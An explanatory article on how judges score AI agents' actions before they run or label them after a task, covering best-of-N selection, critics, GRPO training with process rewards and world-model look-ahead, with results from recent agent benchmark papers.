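# Judging AI agents' actions before they run or after the task is finished

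## What does it mean to judge an action before or after it runs?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by taking actions in an environment, such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a simulated kitchen, and reading the results. People who build and train agents often want a rating for each action as well as a check on whether the agent finished the task. The judge that supplies these ratings can be a person, a language model with a written prompt, or a scorer trained for the job. It can score a proposed action before execution, when the action has no consequences yet, or label the steps of a finished attempt afterwards, when it can also see what happened later.

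Suppose a user asks an agent to put a heated mug on the side table, and the agent has reached the table with a cold mug. It can put the mug down, which takes one action and looks like progress. It can walk to the microwave, which takes it away from the table and begins a detour of several actions. Or it can check what it is holding, which changes nothing in the kitchen. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between table and microwave in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where the tested models often put the cold mug down.

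The agent's policy is its rule for choosing among such options, and training changes that rule. Each option is a candidate action, which the agent may or may not run. A step is one action together with the observation that follows it, here perhaps "place the mug" and the reply that the mug is now on the table. The trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the first observation to the end. The prefix is the part of that record up to the choice, here the request, the search for a mug and the arrival at the table. Usage varies a little between papers. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes the agent's written reasoning in the step, whereas Liu and colleagues show the judge only observations and actions.

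### What the judge has to go on

A verdict on "place the mug" can rest on very different amounts of information.

| What the judge may see | At the side table | When it becomes available |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and action only | The request, the record so far, and the proposal to place the mug | Before the action runs |
| A predicted next observation | A model's guess that the mug will be on the table, still cold | Before the action runs |
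| The real next observation | The simulator's reply that the mug is on the table | Just after the action runs |
| The whole trajectory | Everything up to the end, including any later trip to the microwave | After the attempt ends |
| An answer key | A reference action for this moment: go to the microwave | Whenever somebody has prepared a key |

The predicted observation comes from a world model, which predicts what the environment would show after an action. It can describe a concrete consequence before the action runs, but it is still a guess. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys how training methods divide credit among an agent's actions. It treats both judges' scores and world-model predictions as stand-ins for an action's real effect until someone has calibrated them against what happens when the agent continues.

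Even the real next observation can fail to show whether an action succeeded. The reply that the mug is on the table is true and reads like success, although the mug is cold. Qiu and colleagues describe the same problem in data analysis and call such cases silent errors. In one of them, an agent claims to have drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map. The code runs and the interpreter's output confirms that the image was saved, but the zone is missing from it. Their judge can query the environment itself, much as a judge in the kitchen could touch the mug, and so find evidence that the recorded reply lacks.

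An answer key differs from the other kinds of evidence because it doesn't have to come from the agent's own attempt. It is usually an action from a successful demonstration, and a simple rule can check whether the agent's action matches it. Applying the rule takes no judgment, but an agent loses marks for taking a different valid route, and the rule can't be used at a moment that no demonstration covers.

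A judge can see the whole trajectory without being given the official result. Liu and colleagues hide the environment's success labels from their judges. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they also replace the final page, which shows a score, with a neutral sentence saying that shopping has ended. The judge can then infer success only from the events.

### Timing, evidence and purpose

Anyone who sets up a judge has to decide when it gives its verdict, what evidence it uses, and what the verdict is for. These decisions are easy to treat as one because some combinations seem natural. A judge that evaluates an action before it runs usually has only the record up to that point and helps to choose the action, while one that evaluates it afterwards usually has the whole record and produces labels for training. Other combinations are also possible.

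A judge that must decide before the agent puts down the mug cannot use the actual response to that action, while a judge that works the next day can use it or do without it. Liu and colleagues take an action from a finished trajectory and ask judges the same question about it, varying how much of the record they see. The shortest view stops at the action, the next adds the observation that came back immediately, and the longest runs to the end of the trajectory. All of these judgments are made after the task is finished, but a judge with the shortest view is in much the same position as one consulted before the action runs. The judges' ranking of the steps changes as they see more of the record.

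Mathematical graders have long worked this way. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a model to rate each step of a worked solution. The model reads the finished solution once and gives a rating at the end of each step. Because this type of language model reads from left to right, its rating of step three cannot draw on step four, even though step four is already written. A retrospective label may therefore have been made with or without hindsight.

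The verdict can serve at least four purposes:

- **Choosing.** The agent proposes several actions and runs the one with the highest rating. With N proposals this is best-of-N selection.
- **Blocking.** The judge stops an action that it rates as unsafe or plainly wrong, whether or not it has a better one to suggest.
- **Training.** The ratings become rewards that change the policy, so that it proposes better actions in future.
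- **Measuring.** The ratings tell people how well an agent performed, or how well the judge itself did.

Timing matters more for blocking an action than for the other uses of a judgement. An agent can easily pick up a mug it has put on a table, but labelling an unauthorised payment afterwards does not bring the money back. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, therefore records when a check happens (before execution, during the run or after the fact) separately from what the check does.

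Training can use labels from finished trajectories or scores for actions that never run. In *PRO-CUA*, for example, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) sample several candidate actions at one screen and reward them without running any. Qiu and colleagues use the same scorer both to select among an agent's attempts and to train the agent. In *Counsel* (2026), language models look for errors in the steps of finished runs, and people then assess those verdicts. The labels are used to test the language models as judges, not to steer or train an agent.

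### Many candidates or known consequences

Before the agent acts at the side table, a judge can compare placing the mug, walking to the microwave and checking what the agent is holding. All three actions start from the same state, so differences in their scores can't come from the task, the history or the number of actions left. Adding a fourth candidate takes little more than another model call. But none of the actions has run, so the judge can't see their consequences. If it makes the agent's mistake of treating a mug on the table as most of the task, it will prefer the wrong action and have no evidence of the error.

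By contrast, a finished trajectory shows where the chosen action led, but not where the alternatives would have led. If the agent placed the mug, noticed nothing and stopped, the record does not show what would have happened had it gone to the microwave, because the agent took only one action at that moment and the kitchen then changed. A second trajectory in which an agent did go to the microwave helps only if that agent was in the same situation. If it had more actions left, or found the microwave already open, the comparison mixes the effect of the choice with the effect of the circumstances.

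Resetting the environment makes both possible. One restores the kitchen to the moment of choice, runs each candidate action and lets the agent continue. Zhang sets out the conditions for a fair comparison. The branches must start from the same effective state, including the parts not recorded in text, and must then share the same policy, action limit and test of success. The average difference in reward between the branches is then an unbiased estimate of the difference the choice makes under those conditions.

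Replaying a situation requires restoring the environment as well as feeding the old text back to the model. A simulated kitchen can restore the temperature of the mug and the position of the microwave door, but a live website may have changed in the meantime, and a sent email cannot be unsent. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 19 propose methods that address this difficulty in some way.

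### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

An outcome reward is a single reward for the whole attempt, such as 1 if a heated mug ends up on the side table and 0 if not. A process reward rates an individual step, and a process reward model produces these ratings. Process rewards are attractive because they help with credit assignment, which means working out how much each step contributed to the result. If an agent takes thirty actions and fails, a single 0 does not show where it went wrong.

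The distinction developed in research on math problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that outcome feedback was enough to get final answers right on school-level problems, but that correct reasoning required feedback on each step or an approximation of it. Lightman and colleagues then collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps on harder problems. A scorer trained on these labels identified correct solutions more reliably than one trained on final results.

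The labels in that second project stop at the first wrong step, which makes sense for a proof or a calculation. That stopping point is less clear for agents, because an agent can recover from a mistake such as putting a cold mug on the table. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is no longer clear-cut in agentic tasks and has to be estimated from eventual outcomes.

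Two quantities from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a policy by reward, make that estimate precise. With an outcome reward R of 1 or 0, they are both probabilities of success:

- V(s) = E[R | s] is the chance of success from state s, before the agent has chosen an action.
- Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a] is the chance of success once the agent takes action a in that state.

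For example, suppose the policy places the mug 60% of the time, goes to the microwave 30% of the time and checks its hand 10% of the time. It then succeeds in 20% of cases after placing the mug, 80% after setting off for the microwave and 40% after checking. These success rates are the Q values, and V is their weighted average, 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40. The difference Q − V, known as the advantage, is −0.20 for placing the mug, +0.40 for going to the microwave and zero for checking. All these values depend on the policy. An agent that never works out how to open the microwave would have a low Q for walking to it, even if the action looks sensible to an observer.

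A judge may therefore answer one of several questions, and the term "process reward" covers more than one of them. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, point out that some researchers use it for a model that rates whether a step is correct, and others for a model that estimates the chance of eventual success. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish whether the task will succeed after an action from whether the action made a useful contribution. If the agent heats the mug and then runs out of actions on the way back, the attempt fails, but the heating was still a useful contribution. Likewise, a pointless detour contributes nothing useful even if the task later succeeds.

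### How scores change the policy

Many of the experiments that train agents use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. PPO, an older method, trains a second model to estimate the expected reward and counts an action as good when it earns more than that estimate. GRPO instead draws a group of samples from the policy, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average, so it doesn't need a second model.

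For example, an agent at the side table might sample four candidate actions, one to go to the microwave, two to place the mug and one to check its hand. The judge scores the first 1 and the others 0. Subtracting the average score of 0.25 gives centred advantages of +0.75 for going to the microwave and −0.25 for each of the others, so training makes the first more likely and the rest less likely. The original form of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, here about 0.43, giving advantages of roughly +1.73 and −0.58. Some later variants omit this division.

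If the judge gives all four candidates the same score, whether 1 or 0, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calculates how often this happens with right-or-wrong scores. If each sample has probability p of scoring 1, all G samples in a group get the same score with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of four, that is about 32% when one candidate in four is good, and about 81% when only one in twenty is. So if a policy rarely proposes the microwave, most of its groups will have identical scores.

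The group can also consist of whole attempts at the same task instead of candidates at one state, as in the usual outcome-based version. If one of four attempts ends with a hot mug on the table, every action in that attempt receives +0.75, including a second look at an empty shelf, and every action in the other three receives −0.25, including any sensible trip to the microwave. Shao and colleagues also tried a version with process rewards, which normalises the ratings of all the steps in the group and then credits each part of an answer with the ratings of its own step and the later ones, so early work can gain from the good steps it leads to.

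## How are candidate actions scored before they run?

Most systems that judge actions before they run work on websites, phones or desktop programs. The agent clicks and types, and the judge reads a screenshot or a text list of the page's buttons and fields. Some of these systems use the verdict to choose among proposed actions or train the agent, and also to send poor proposals back for another try.

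### Choosing among several proposals

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, built a scorer for web agents that works from a checklist. It first turns the user's request into a few subgoals. For each proposed action it then writes some feedback and marks every subgoal "Yes", "No" or "In Progress". The score comes from the probabilities that the model gives to those words:

score = average over the subgoals of [P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress)]

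The scorer can repeat this with several samples of feedback and average the results. The agent runs the action with the highest score.

In the kitchen example, the checklist might read "find a mug", "heat it", "put it on the side table". Suppose walking to the microwave scores 1 on the first item, 0.4 on the second (an 80% chance of "In Progress") and 0 on the third, an average of 0.47. Placing the cold mug on the table might score 1, 0 and 0.9, an average of 0.63, so the agent would choose that instead. If the last item reads "put the heated mug on the side table", placing the cold mug should score almost 0 on it, and its average drops to about 0.33. Rewording one item can therefore change which action the agent chooses. Kim and colleagues found that better checklists gave more reliable scores, up to a limit set by the scorer's own ability.

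The scorer was trained on about 40,000 pairs of actions, each with a good and a bad action for the same moment in a task. The good action comes from a human expert's demonstration, and the bad one comes from one of various models. An action counts as bad mainly because it differs from the expert's. Rules remove some alternatives that would also have worked, such as typing straight into a search box that the expert clicked on first.

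On WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites, the language model GPT-4o-mini finished 23.6% of the tasks on its own. When it proposed five actions at each step and the larger version of the scorer chose among them, it finished 34.6%. The stronger GPT-4o improved from 31.5% to 39.4%.

A weak judge can lower an agent's success rate. When GPT-4o-mini chose among GPT-4o's proposals, even with a checklist, GPT-4o's success rate fell to 26.7%. When GPT-4o-mini chose among its own proposals without a checklist, its rate fell from 23.6% to 15.8%. Picking one of the five proposals at random should have left the rate roughly unchanged, so GPT-4o-mini probably tended to choose worse actions.

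Kim and colleagues also describe their scorer's most common errors. It sometimes gives a low score to a scroll that would have brought the needed information into view. It misjudges what earlier actions have achieved, which leads the agent to repeat them. Some of its checklists include features that the website doesn't have, such as a filter. A better model might avoid the last two errors, but scoring scrolls correctly is harder because the information that would justify a scroll appears only after it has run.

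A checklist can also fail when a page changes or the task takes an unexpected turn. *WebArbiter* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the judge write its own principles at each step, such as "correctness of reasoning" or "task progress". The judge compares two proposed actions against these principles and picks the one it prefers. It first learns to imitate justifications written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 when its verdict matches the known preference and −1 when it doesn't.

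Judges pick the better of two actions more reliably than the best of five. Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,150 decisions from successful runs, each with one right action and four wrong ones. GPT-5 preferred the right action in 82.1% of pairs, but ranked it above all four wrong ones in only 65.5% of decisions. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better on pairs (82.6%) but ranked the right action first much less often (56.9%), so accuracy on pairs is a poor basis for choosing a judge to guide an agent. The larger version of WebArbiter, with 7 billion parameters, ranked the right action first 9.1 percentage points more often than GPT-5. When it guided agents on WebArena-lite, they completed up to 6.4 percentage points more of the tasks than agents guided by Web-Shepherd.

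In plain best-of-N selection, the agent discards the proposed actions it does not run. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) keeps them in a queue so that the agent can return to an earlier page and try another branch. To go back, the system opens a second browser tab, replays the steps there and checks each page against a stored copy. Some actions, such as submitting a form, permanently change the site and prevent the agent from going back. The system delays these actions where it can, and after running one it discards every earlier branch.

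With GPT-4o as the agent, the full system finished 60.0% of 155 WebArena-lite tasks, against 47.7% for a simple agent that proposes one action at a time. Scoring several candidates did not produce that gain by itself. Limiting the simple agent to actions that were possible on the current page, and rejecting those that would plainly fail, such as a click on a disabled button, raised its result to 53.5%. When the agent then generated several candidates and chose among them, it finished one task fewer (52.9%) while generating almost three times as many actions. Adding a basic form of tree search to an improved version of that agent lowered its result from 54.8% to 51.6%. Most of the later gain came when Dihan and colleagues changed the rule for picking actions from the queue to consider an action's type and the progress so far as well as its score.

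A judge can also choose among finished attempts instead of individual actions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches in *Agent-Editing World Model*, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. In one, the judge chose among three candidate actions at every step. In the other, it compared up to three finished attempts and submitted the best. The table gives average scores over six benchmarks of web search, command-line work and software engineering, for three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model.

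| Agent | No selection | Best of three actions at each step | Best of three finished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 28.5 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.5 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 42.2 | 45.4 | 45.6 |

The two approaches perform almost equally well on average. But the comparison changes what the judge chooses as well as when, because a judge of finished attempts must pick a whole attempt and cannot combine the good start of one with the good end of another. The comparison also assumes that the agent may attempt the task three times. Repeated attempts are harmless in web search, but in an example from Kim and colleagues, an agent that makes eight attempts to book a flight may buy eight tickets.

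### Sending a proposal back

The agent can instead propose one action and try again only if the judge objects, which takes less computation. Researchers often call such a judge a critic, or a pre-operative critic. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic that reads the task, the history, the current screenshot and the proposed action, writes a short reason, and answers yes or no. After a "no", the agent must propose something else, up to a maximum of three attempts. The critic judges each action separately because a judge that compares two actions must pick a winner even when both are useless.

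Training the critic requires examples of wrong actions, but recorded runs don't label them, and even a successful run may contain wasted steps. Wu and colleagues therefore created errors by altering good demonstrations. They inserted typing before the click that activates a text field, repeated clicks that had already worked, moved clicks to the wrong button, and ended tasks too early or too late. This produced about 150,000 wrong actions, which they combined with 160,000 right ones. In a smaller trial, a critic trained on these artificial errors reached 60.0% accuracy. A critic trained on errors identified by GPT-4o reached 55.4%, lower than the untrained model's 58.3%.

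The finished critic correctly judged 68.0% of 738 human-labelled cases, about the same as GPT-5 (68.2%) and better than GPT-4o (62.2%). The actions were correct in half of the cases, so random guessing would score about 50%. The accuracy and F1 score that Wu and colleagues report together imply that the critic approved about 86% of the correct actions and about half of the incorrect ones, so most of its errors were approvals of incorrect actions.

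With this critic, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B improved from 29.2% to 31.0% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and also improved on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. Its results tended to fall when GPT-4o was the critic, which Wu and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o misjudging what was on the screen.

A rough calculation suggests why the gain is small. Suppose 70% of an agent's proposals are right, and the critic passes 86% of right actions and 50% of wrong ones. It then rejects about a quarter of all proposals, and two in five of those were right. If a second proposal also has a 70% chance of being right, the agent runs a right action about 78% of the time. But an agent that made the first proposal because it misunderstood the page will often misunderstand it again, so the retry takes time and changes little.

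The critic can also give reasons for a low score. In *Web-Shepherd*, the agent used the critic's feedback to revise an action whenever it scored lower than the previous step. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on WebArena-lite from 23.6% to 27.9%, less than half the gain from choosing among five proposed actions.

Sun and colleagues go further and let the judge rewrite actions. Their model labels each proposal as critical, exploratory or noisy, and rewrites both the action and the reasoning in the noisy ones. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the 35B agent scored 40.9% without a judge, 36.2% when it simply proposed again after a "noisy" verdict, 41.8% when it received a hint, and 48.1% when the judge rewrote the proposal. On command-line tasks, proposing again raised the score from 37.1% to 40.4%, and rewriting raised it to 48.3%.

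This advantage comes from better actions as well as better verdicts. The rewriting model learned from revisions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model than the agent. When Sun and colleagues applied its rewrites at random moments, as often as the judge would have triggered them, the BrowseComp score was still 44.1%. With a more capable agent, Qwen3.5-Plus, the method helped on BrowseComp but only a little on command-line and software tasks.

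### Training on actions that never run

Choosing among candidate actions or sending one back to the agent doesn't change the agent, so the judge has to run at every step of every task. PRO-CUA (He and colleagues) uses the judge only during training. It trains an agent to operate websites from screenshots, and it separates the slow work of visiting the sites from updating the agent's policy.

In each of ten rounds, the current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with at most 20 steps per task and enough randomness that it tries different routes. At every step, the system records the situation, which consists of the task, the agent's earlier thoughts and actions, and the current screenshot. Training then runs without the websites, because live pages respond slowly and running a browser inside the training loop would leave expensive hardware idle. Given a recorded situation, the agent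 proposes a new group of actions without using the action it originally took there, and none of the new actions is run.

The situations come from the agent's own attempts because an expert's demonstrations rarely show the kinds of trouble a learner gets into. He and colleagues keep only attempts in which the agent stopped and gave an answer, right or wrong, since an agent stuck on one page produces many near-identical records. This filter limits the benefit of using the agent's own attempts because it discards those that ran out of steps, some of which would have shown trouble the agent needs to learn to escape.

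The judge receives the task, the action history, the proposed action and the screenshot. The system marks on the screenshot where a click would land. The judge is instructed to reject an action that aims at the wrong element, assumes something the screen does not show, repeats or wastes a step, or fails to bring the task closer to completion. It is also instructed to imagine the result of the action, and to reject the action if it can think of a strictly better one. The judge gives its reasoning and then a verdict, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0.

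GRPO then turns the rewards within each group into advantages, as in the kitchen example. A proposal gets the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group that the judge accepts, so training most strongly reinforces good actions that the agent seldom proposes.

The usual alternative compares each proposal with a reference action. He and colleagues ran this as a baseline, with the following reward:

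- reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × accuracy
- accuracy = type × text × location

Each term of the reward is 1 or 0. The format term is 1 if a program can read the agent's output. The type term is 1 if the action is of the same kind as the reference, for example a click. The location term requires a click to land inside the reference element. The text term requires the typed words to match the reference text with a word-level F1 score above 0.5. If the reference types "wireless noise cancelling headphones", then "wireless headphones" passes with an F1 of 0.67, since all of its words are correct and it contains half of the required words. "Headphones" alone scores 0.4 and fails. The accuracy terms are multiplied together, so if one of them fails, the whole reward drops to 0.1.

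Here the reference actions come from the agent's own successful attempts. Choosing them therefore requires later evidence that the attempt succeeded, which the PRO-CUA judge doesn't need. A successful attempt can still include useless actions. If the agent scrolled needlessly on its way to the right answer, matching rewards the scroll and penalizes a proposal to skip it. Matching also can't use failed attempts, because they contain no trusted reference actions.

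He and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward by training the 4B agent (4 billion parameters) only on situations from successful attempts, where both can be used. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, the untrained agent finished 27.5% of tasks. Training with reference matching raised that to 34.7%. Training with a judge raised it to 36.6% when the judge was Qwen3-VL-4B, a model of the agent's own family and size, and to 36.8% when it was GPT-5-mini. Training with a judge did better by only about two points, which is a thin margin on live websites when each method has a single reported figure.

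In the main experiments, PRO-CUA also uses the failed attempts. In the table below, "imitation" means ordinary supervised training on the agent's own successful attempts. The figures are the percentages of tasks that GPT-5 judged finished, based on the full record of each attempt.

| Agent | Training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 |
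| 4B | Imitation | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 |
| 4B | Reference matching | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 |
| 4B | PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 |
| 8B | None | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
| 8B | Imitation | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| 8B | Reference matching | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| 8B | PRO-CUA | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA clearly outperforms reference matching on Mind2Web-Live and on WebVoyager, the benchmark closest to its training tasks. On Online Mind2Web, the 4B agent scores 28.8%, below reference matching's 29.9%, and the 8B agent leads by only two points. The 4B agent's lead on WebVoyager grows from about 2 points with only successful attempts to 7.7 points when failed attempts are included. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the judge scoring situations that have no reference action, more than from it scoring more accurately where a reference exists.

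PRO-CUA's lead over imitation is even larger, at 12.7 points for the 4B agent on WebVoyager. The two methods differ in too many other ways to attribute this lead to scoring actions before they run rather than selecting good attempts afterwards. Imitation trains the agent to copy every thought and action in a successful attempt, so the agent never learns that an action was bad. PRO-CUA uses reinforcement learning, compares good proposals with bad ones, and also draws on failed attempts. A test of timing alone would keep the situations, proposals and learning method the same, and vary only whether the judge could see what happened next.

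### Does training tolerate a noisy judge better?

He et al. argue that a judge used for training doesn't need to be as accurate as one used for selection. During selection, a single wrong preference immediately leads to an action on a website, while training uses many verdicts, so mistakes can cancel out.

He and colleagues' evidence is that training with two quite different judges produced almost equally good agents. GPT-5-mini gave an average reward of about 0.5, and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 0.7. This shows that training can work with judges of different strictness, as expected with GRPO, which removes much of any general leniency by subtracting the group's average reward. It does not show how many wrong verdicts training can tolerate. He and colleagues also did not use the same judges to select actions, so they have not tested their comparison with best-of-N experimentally.

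A small calculation shows where the argument holds. Suppose one of four candidates at the side table is right. The judge accepts a right action 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and its errors are independent. For selection, the agent picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all four if the judge accepts none. The chance that it runs the right action is:

- 0.8 × 0.738 ≈ 0.590, for the cases where the judge accepts the right action. The factor 0.738 is the average chance of picking it from the accepted candidates.
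- 0.2 × 0.8³ × 0.25 ≈ 0.026, for the cases where the judge accepts nothing and the agent happens to pick the right action.

The total is about 62%, far better than the 25% from a blind pick, but the agent still does the wrong thing nearly four times in ten.

When the same verdicts are used as rewards, the right action earns 0.8 on average and each wrong one earns 0.2. The group's average is 0.35, so the right action has an average advantage of +0.45 and each wrong one has −0.15. A perfect judge would give +0.75 and −0.25, so the judge's errors shrink the average advantages by two fifths but don't change their signs. In a single group, the right action gets a positive advantage about 79% of the time, a negative one about 10% of the time, and zero in the remaining 11%, when all four verdicts agree. Over many groups, updates toward the right action outnumber updates away from it by about eight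 to one, so the trained agent can end up choosing the right action far more often than 62% of the time.

Training has this advantage because the judge's errors can cancel over many repetitions, and repeated judging can also help when selecting an action. If the judge gives five independent verdicts on each candidate and the majority decides, it accepts a right action about 94% of the time and a wrong one about 6% of the time. The agent then runs the right action about 88% of the time, but this takes five times as much judging. In training, the errors cancel only if similar situations come up often enough, which may not happen with a rare kind of page.

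Systematic errors do not cancel out, so asking the same judge again or collecting more data does not help. Suppose the judge mistakes placing the mug on the table for progress and accepts that wrong action 90% of the time, while everything else stays the same. Selection then runs it about 46% of the time and the right action, going to the microwave, about 38%. In training, placing the mug gets an average reward of 0.9 and going to the microwave 0.8. Both become more likely at first, at the expense of the other two actions, but an agent that always places the mug gets the highest reward. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which may stop this shift early. Without that penalty, long training could leave the right action with almost no chance of being chosen, which is worse than the 38% under selection.

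The scroll that Kim and colleagues describe could lead to this kind of error. PRO-CUA instructs the judge to reject useless scrolling, but the judge can't tell from the screenshot whether there is anything useful further down the page. If it usually guesses that there isn't, the agent will learn to stop scrolling.

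## Can a predicted outcome stand in for the real one?

Look-ahead adds a world model's predictions to best-of-N selection. The agent proposes several candidate actions, and the world model predicts the next observation for each one, such as what a scroll would bring into view, which the current screenshot doesn't show. To look further ahead, a model picks a plausible next action in the predicted situation, and the world model predicts the result. This repeats for a set number of steps. The judge then compares the predicted futures, and the agent runs only the first action of the best one before starting again from the real observation.

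With three candidate actions and three steps predicted for each, the system makes nine predictions for each real action. A prediction can describe the whole next state or only what would change. Describing only the changes suits websites, because a page can run to thousands of tokens and an action usually alters little of it, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that describe outcomes in text.

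When the agent proposes placing the mug on the side table, a judge without predictions has to work out that the mug would still be cold. A world model can supply that prediction ("the mug is on the table, still cold"), but it works from the same record and proposed action that the judge already has. The prediction adds information only if the world model has learned something about the environment that the judge hasn't, for example from records of many earlier actions. If the same language model both predicts and judges, look-ahead mainly makes it spell out the consequences before it decides.

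Look-ahead also brings a new kind of error, in which the judge rewards a consequence that would not occur. Suppose the world model predicts that the microwave will heat the mug, but the microwave is broken. The judge rightly prefers a future with a hot mug, so the agent heads for the microwave. A better judge with the same information would have made the same choice.

Such errors compound over successive steps, because each prediction starts from the one before. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, three in a row will all be right about 73% of the time, and five in a row about 59%. A world model's accuracy depends heavily on the environment. Li and colleagues report that models trained on recorded steps predict the next observation about 99% of the time in ALFWorld, the household simulation from the mug example, but do much worse in the simulated shop WebShop. Language models that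 are only prompted are unreliable even in text games.

### Predictions backed by documentation

In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well three language models could predict outcomes on websites and desktops. Given a state and an action, the models picked the correct next observation from two options 77% to 86% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They were about as good (84% to 87%) at telling which of two sequences of screens came from a successful attempt. They did worse at planning whole tasks, with only 50% to 65% of their plans matching the documented procedure. Retrieved tutorials raised that to between 85% and 95%. The planning test had only 40 cases, and it measures whether a model knows a procedure more than whether it can predict a screen.

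R-WoM therefore gives the world model documents to work from. It turns the task into a search query, retrieves passages from a collection of tutorials, and has a language model sort them by relevance. The world model reads these passages and predicts several steps ahead for each candidate action, in one chain of reasoning. It then ranks the predicted futures against each other, because scoring them separately often fails to distinguish futures that all look plausible. In one task, the agent must copy a picture from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. The agent loses the cursor's position and gets stuck without a tutorial, but with one it uses the "Insert Image" command, which keeps the cursor where it was.

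On 87 OSWorld tasks that had tutorials, a plain agent using Claude-3.7-Sonnet finished 28.5%. Adding only tutorials barely changed the result (27.8%), and adding only look-ahead raised it to 31.2%. R-WoM, which combines the two, reached 38.5%. It also did best on 113 WebArena tasks, but its 34.6% was only slightly above the 32.8% for tutorials alone. Look-ahead without tutorials got worse beyond two steps, while R-WoM improved up to about three steps and then declined, so the tutorials delayed the compounding of errors but didn't prevent it.

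These results don't show how much of the gain came from prediction, because Mei and colleagues did not test a judge that read the tutorials and chose among candidates without seeing any predicted future.

### Look-ahead with a perfect predictor

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, ran the missing comparison between predicted and real outcomes. Their agent proposes three candidate actions at each step, and a judge built on the same language model picks one. The agent and the judge both read a tutorial written for the task or found online. In some runs the judge also saw text predictions made with their own version of R-WoM, and in others it saw real screenshots of what followed each action. To get the screenshots, they saved the virtual machine's state, ran each candidate, recorded the screen and restored the saved state. These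 screenshots show what a perfect visual world model would predict.

The table gives success rates for the model Qwen3-VL-32B, averaged over three runs. The OSWorld results cover 360 everyday desktop tasks, with up to 50 steps each, and the ScienceBoard results cover 169 tasks in scientific software.

| What the judge sees of the future | OSWorld, no tutorial | OSWorld, tutorial | ScienceBoard, tutorial |
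|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.4 | 57.4 | 40.2 |
| Text prediction, one step | 48.2 | 54.0 | 35.3 |
| Text prediction, two steps | 49.4 | 51.5 | 37.5 |
| Real screenshots, one step | 46.8 | 57.5 | 39.1 |
| Real screenshots, two steps | 50.6 | 57.7 | 40.4 |

Seeing the real future two steps ahead raised the success rate by about three points without a tutorial, but by almost nothing with one. Text predictions lowered the success rate when a tutorial was provided. On OSWorld, they barely changed the success rate of the stronger model Qwen3.8-27B, which was 70.2% to 71.7% with them and 71.0% without.

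Part of the explanation is that the tutorial gives the judge information the prediction would have provided, but most of the tutorial's benefit came through the agent. Success on OSWorld was 47.4% without tutorials, 47.9% when only the judge read the tutorial, and 55.4% when only the agent read it. When the agent proposes better actions, the judge has fewer bad ones to reject, whether or not it sees predicted outcomes.

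Even without a tutorial, real screenshots one step ahead made no clear difference. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classify 2,116 failures by cause in runs with real future screenshots. Most often, the agent and the judge believed the task was complete when it wasn't, and the judge chose to stop. Next most often, the judge misread what remained to be done, and often picked an action that had already failed. A more accurate world model would not correct either mistake. The screenshots did help where a tutorial left out steps and an action had an obvious effect, such as a website opening or a new file appearing.

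All the judges in this experiment were prompted general models from one family. A judge trained to interpret future screens might gain more from them, though Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Tang and colleagues in which a visual world model added little once the judge was well trained.

The same difficulty appears when agents decide for themselves whether to look ahead. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before running it. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, navigating indoors and moving objects with a robot arm. With the copy available, the average success rate fell by four to eight percentage points for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and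 GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 gained more on the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

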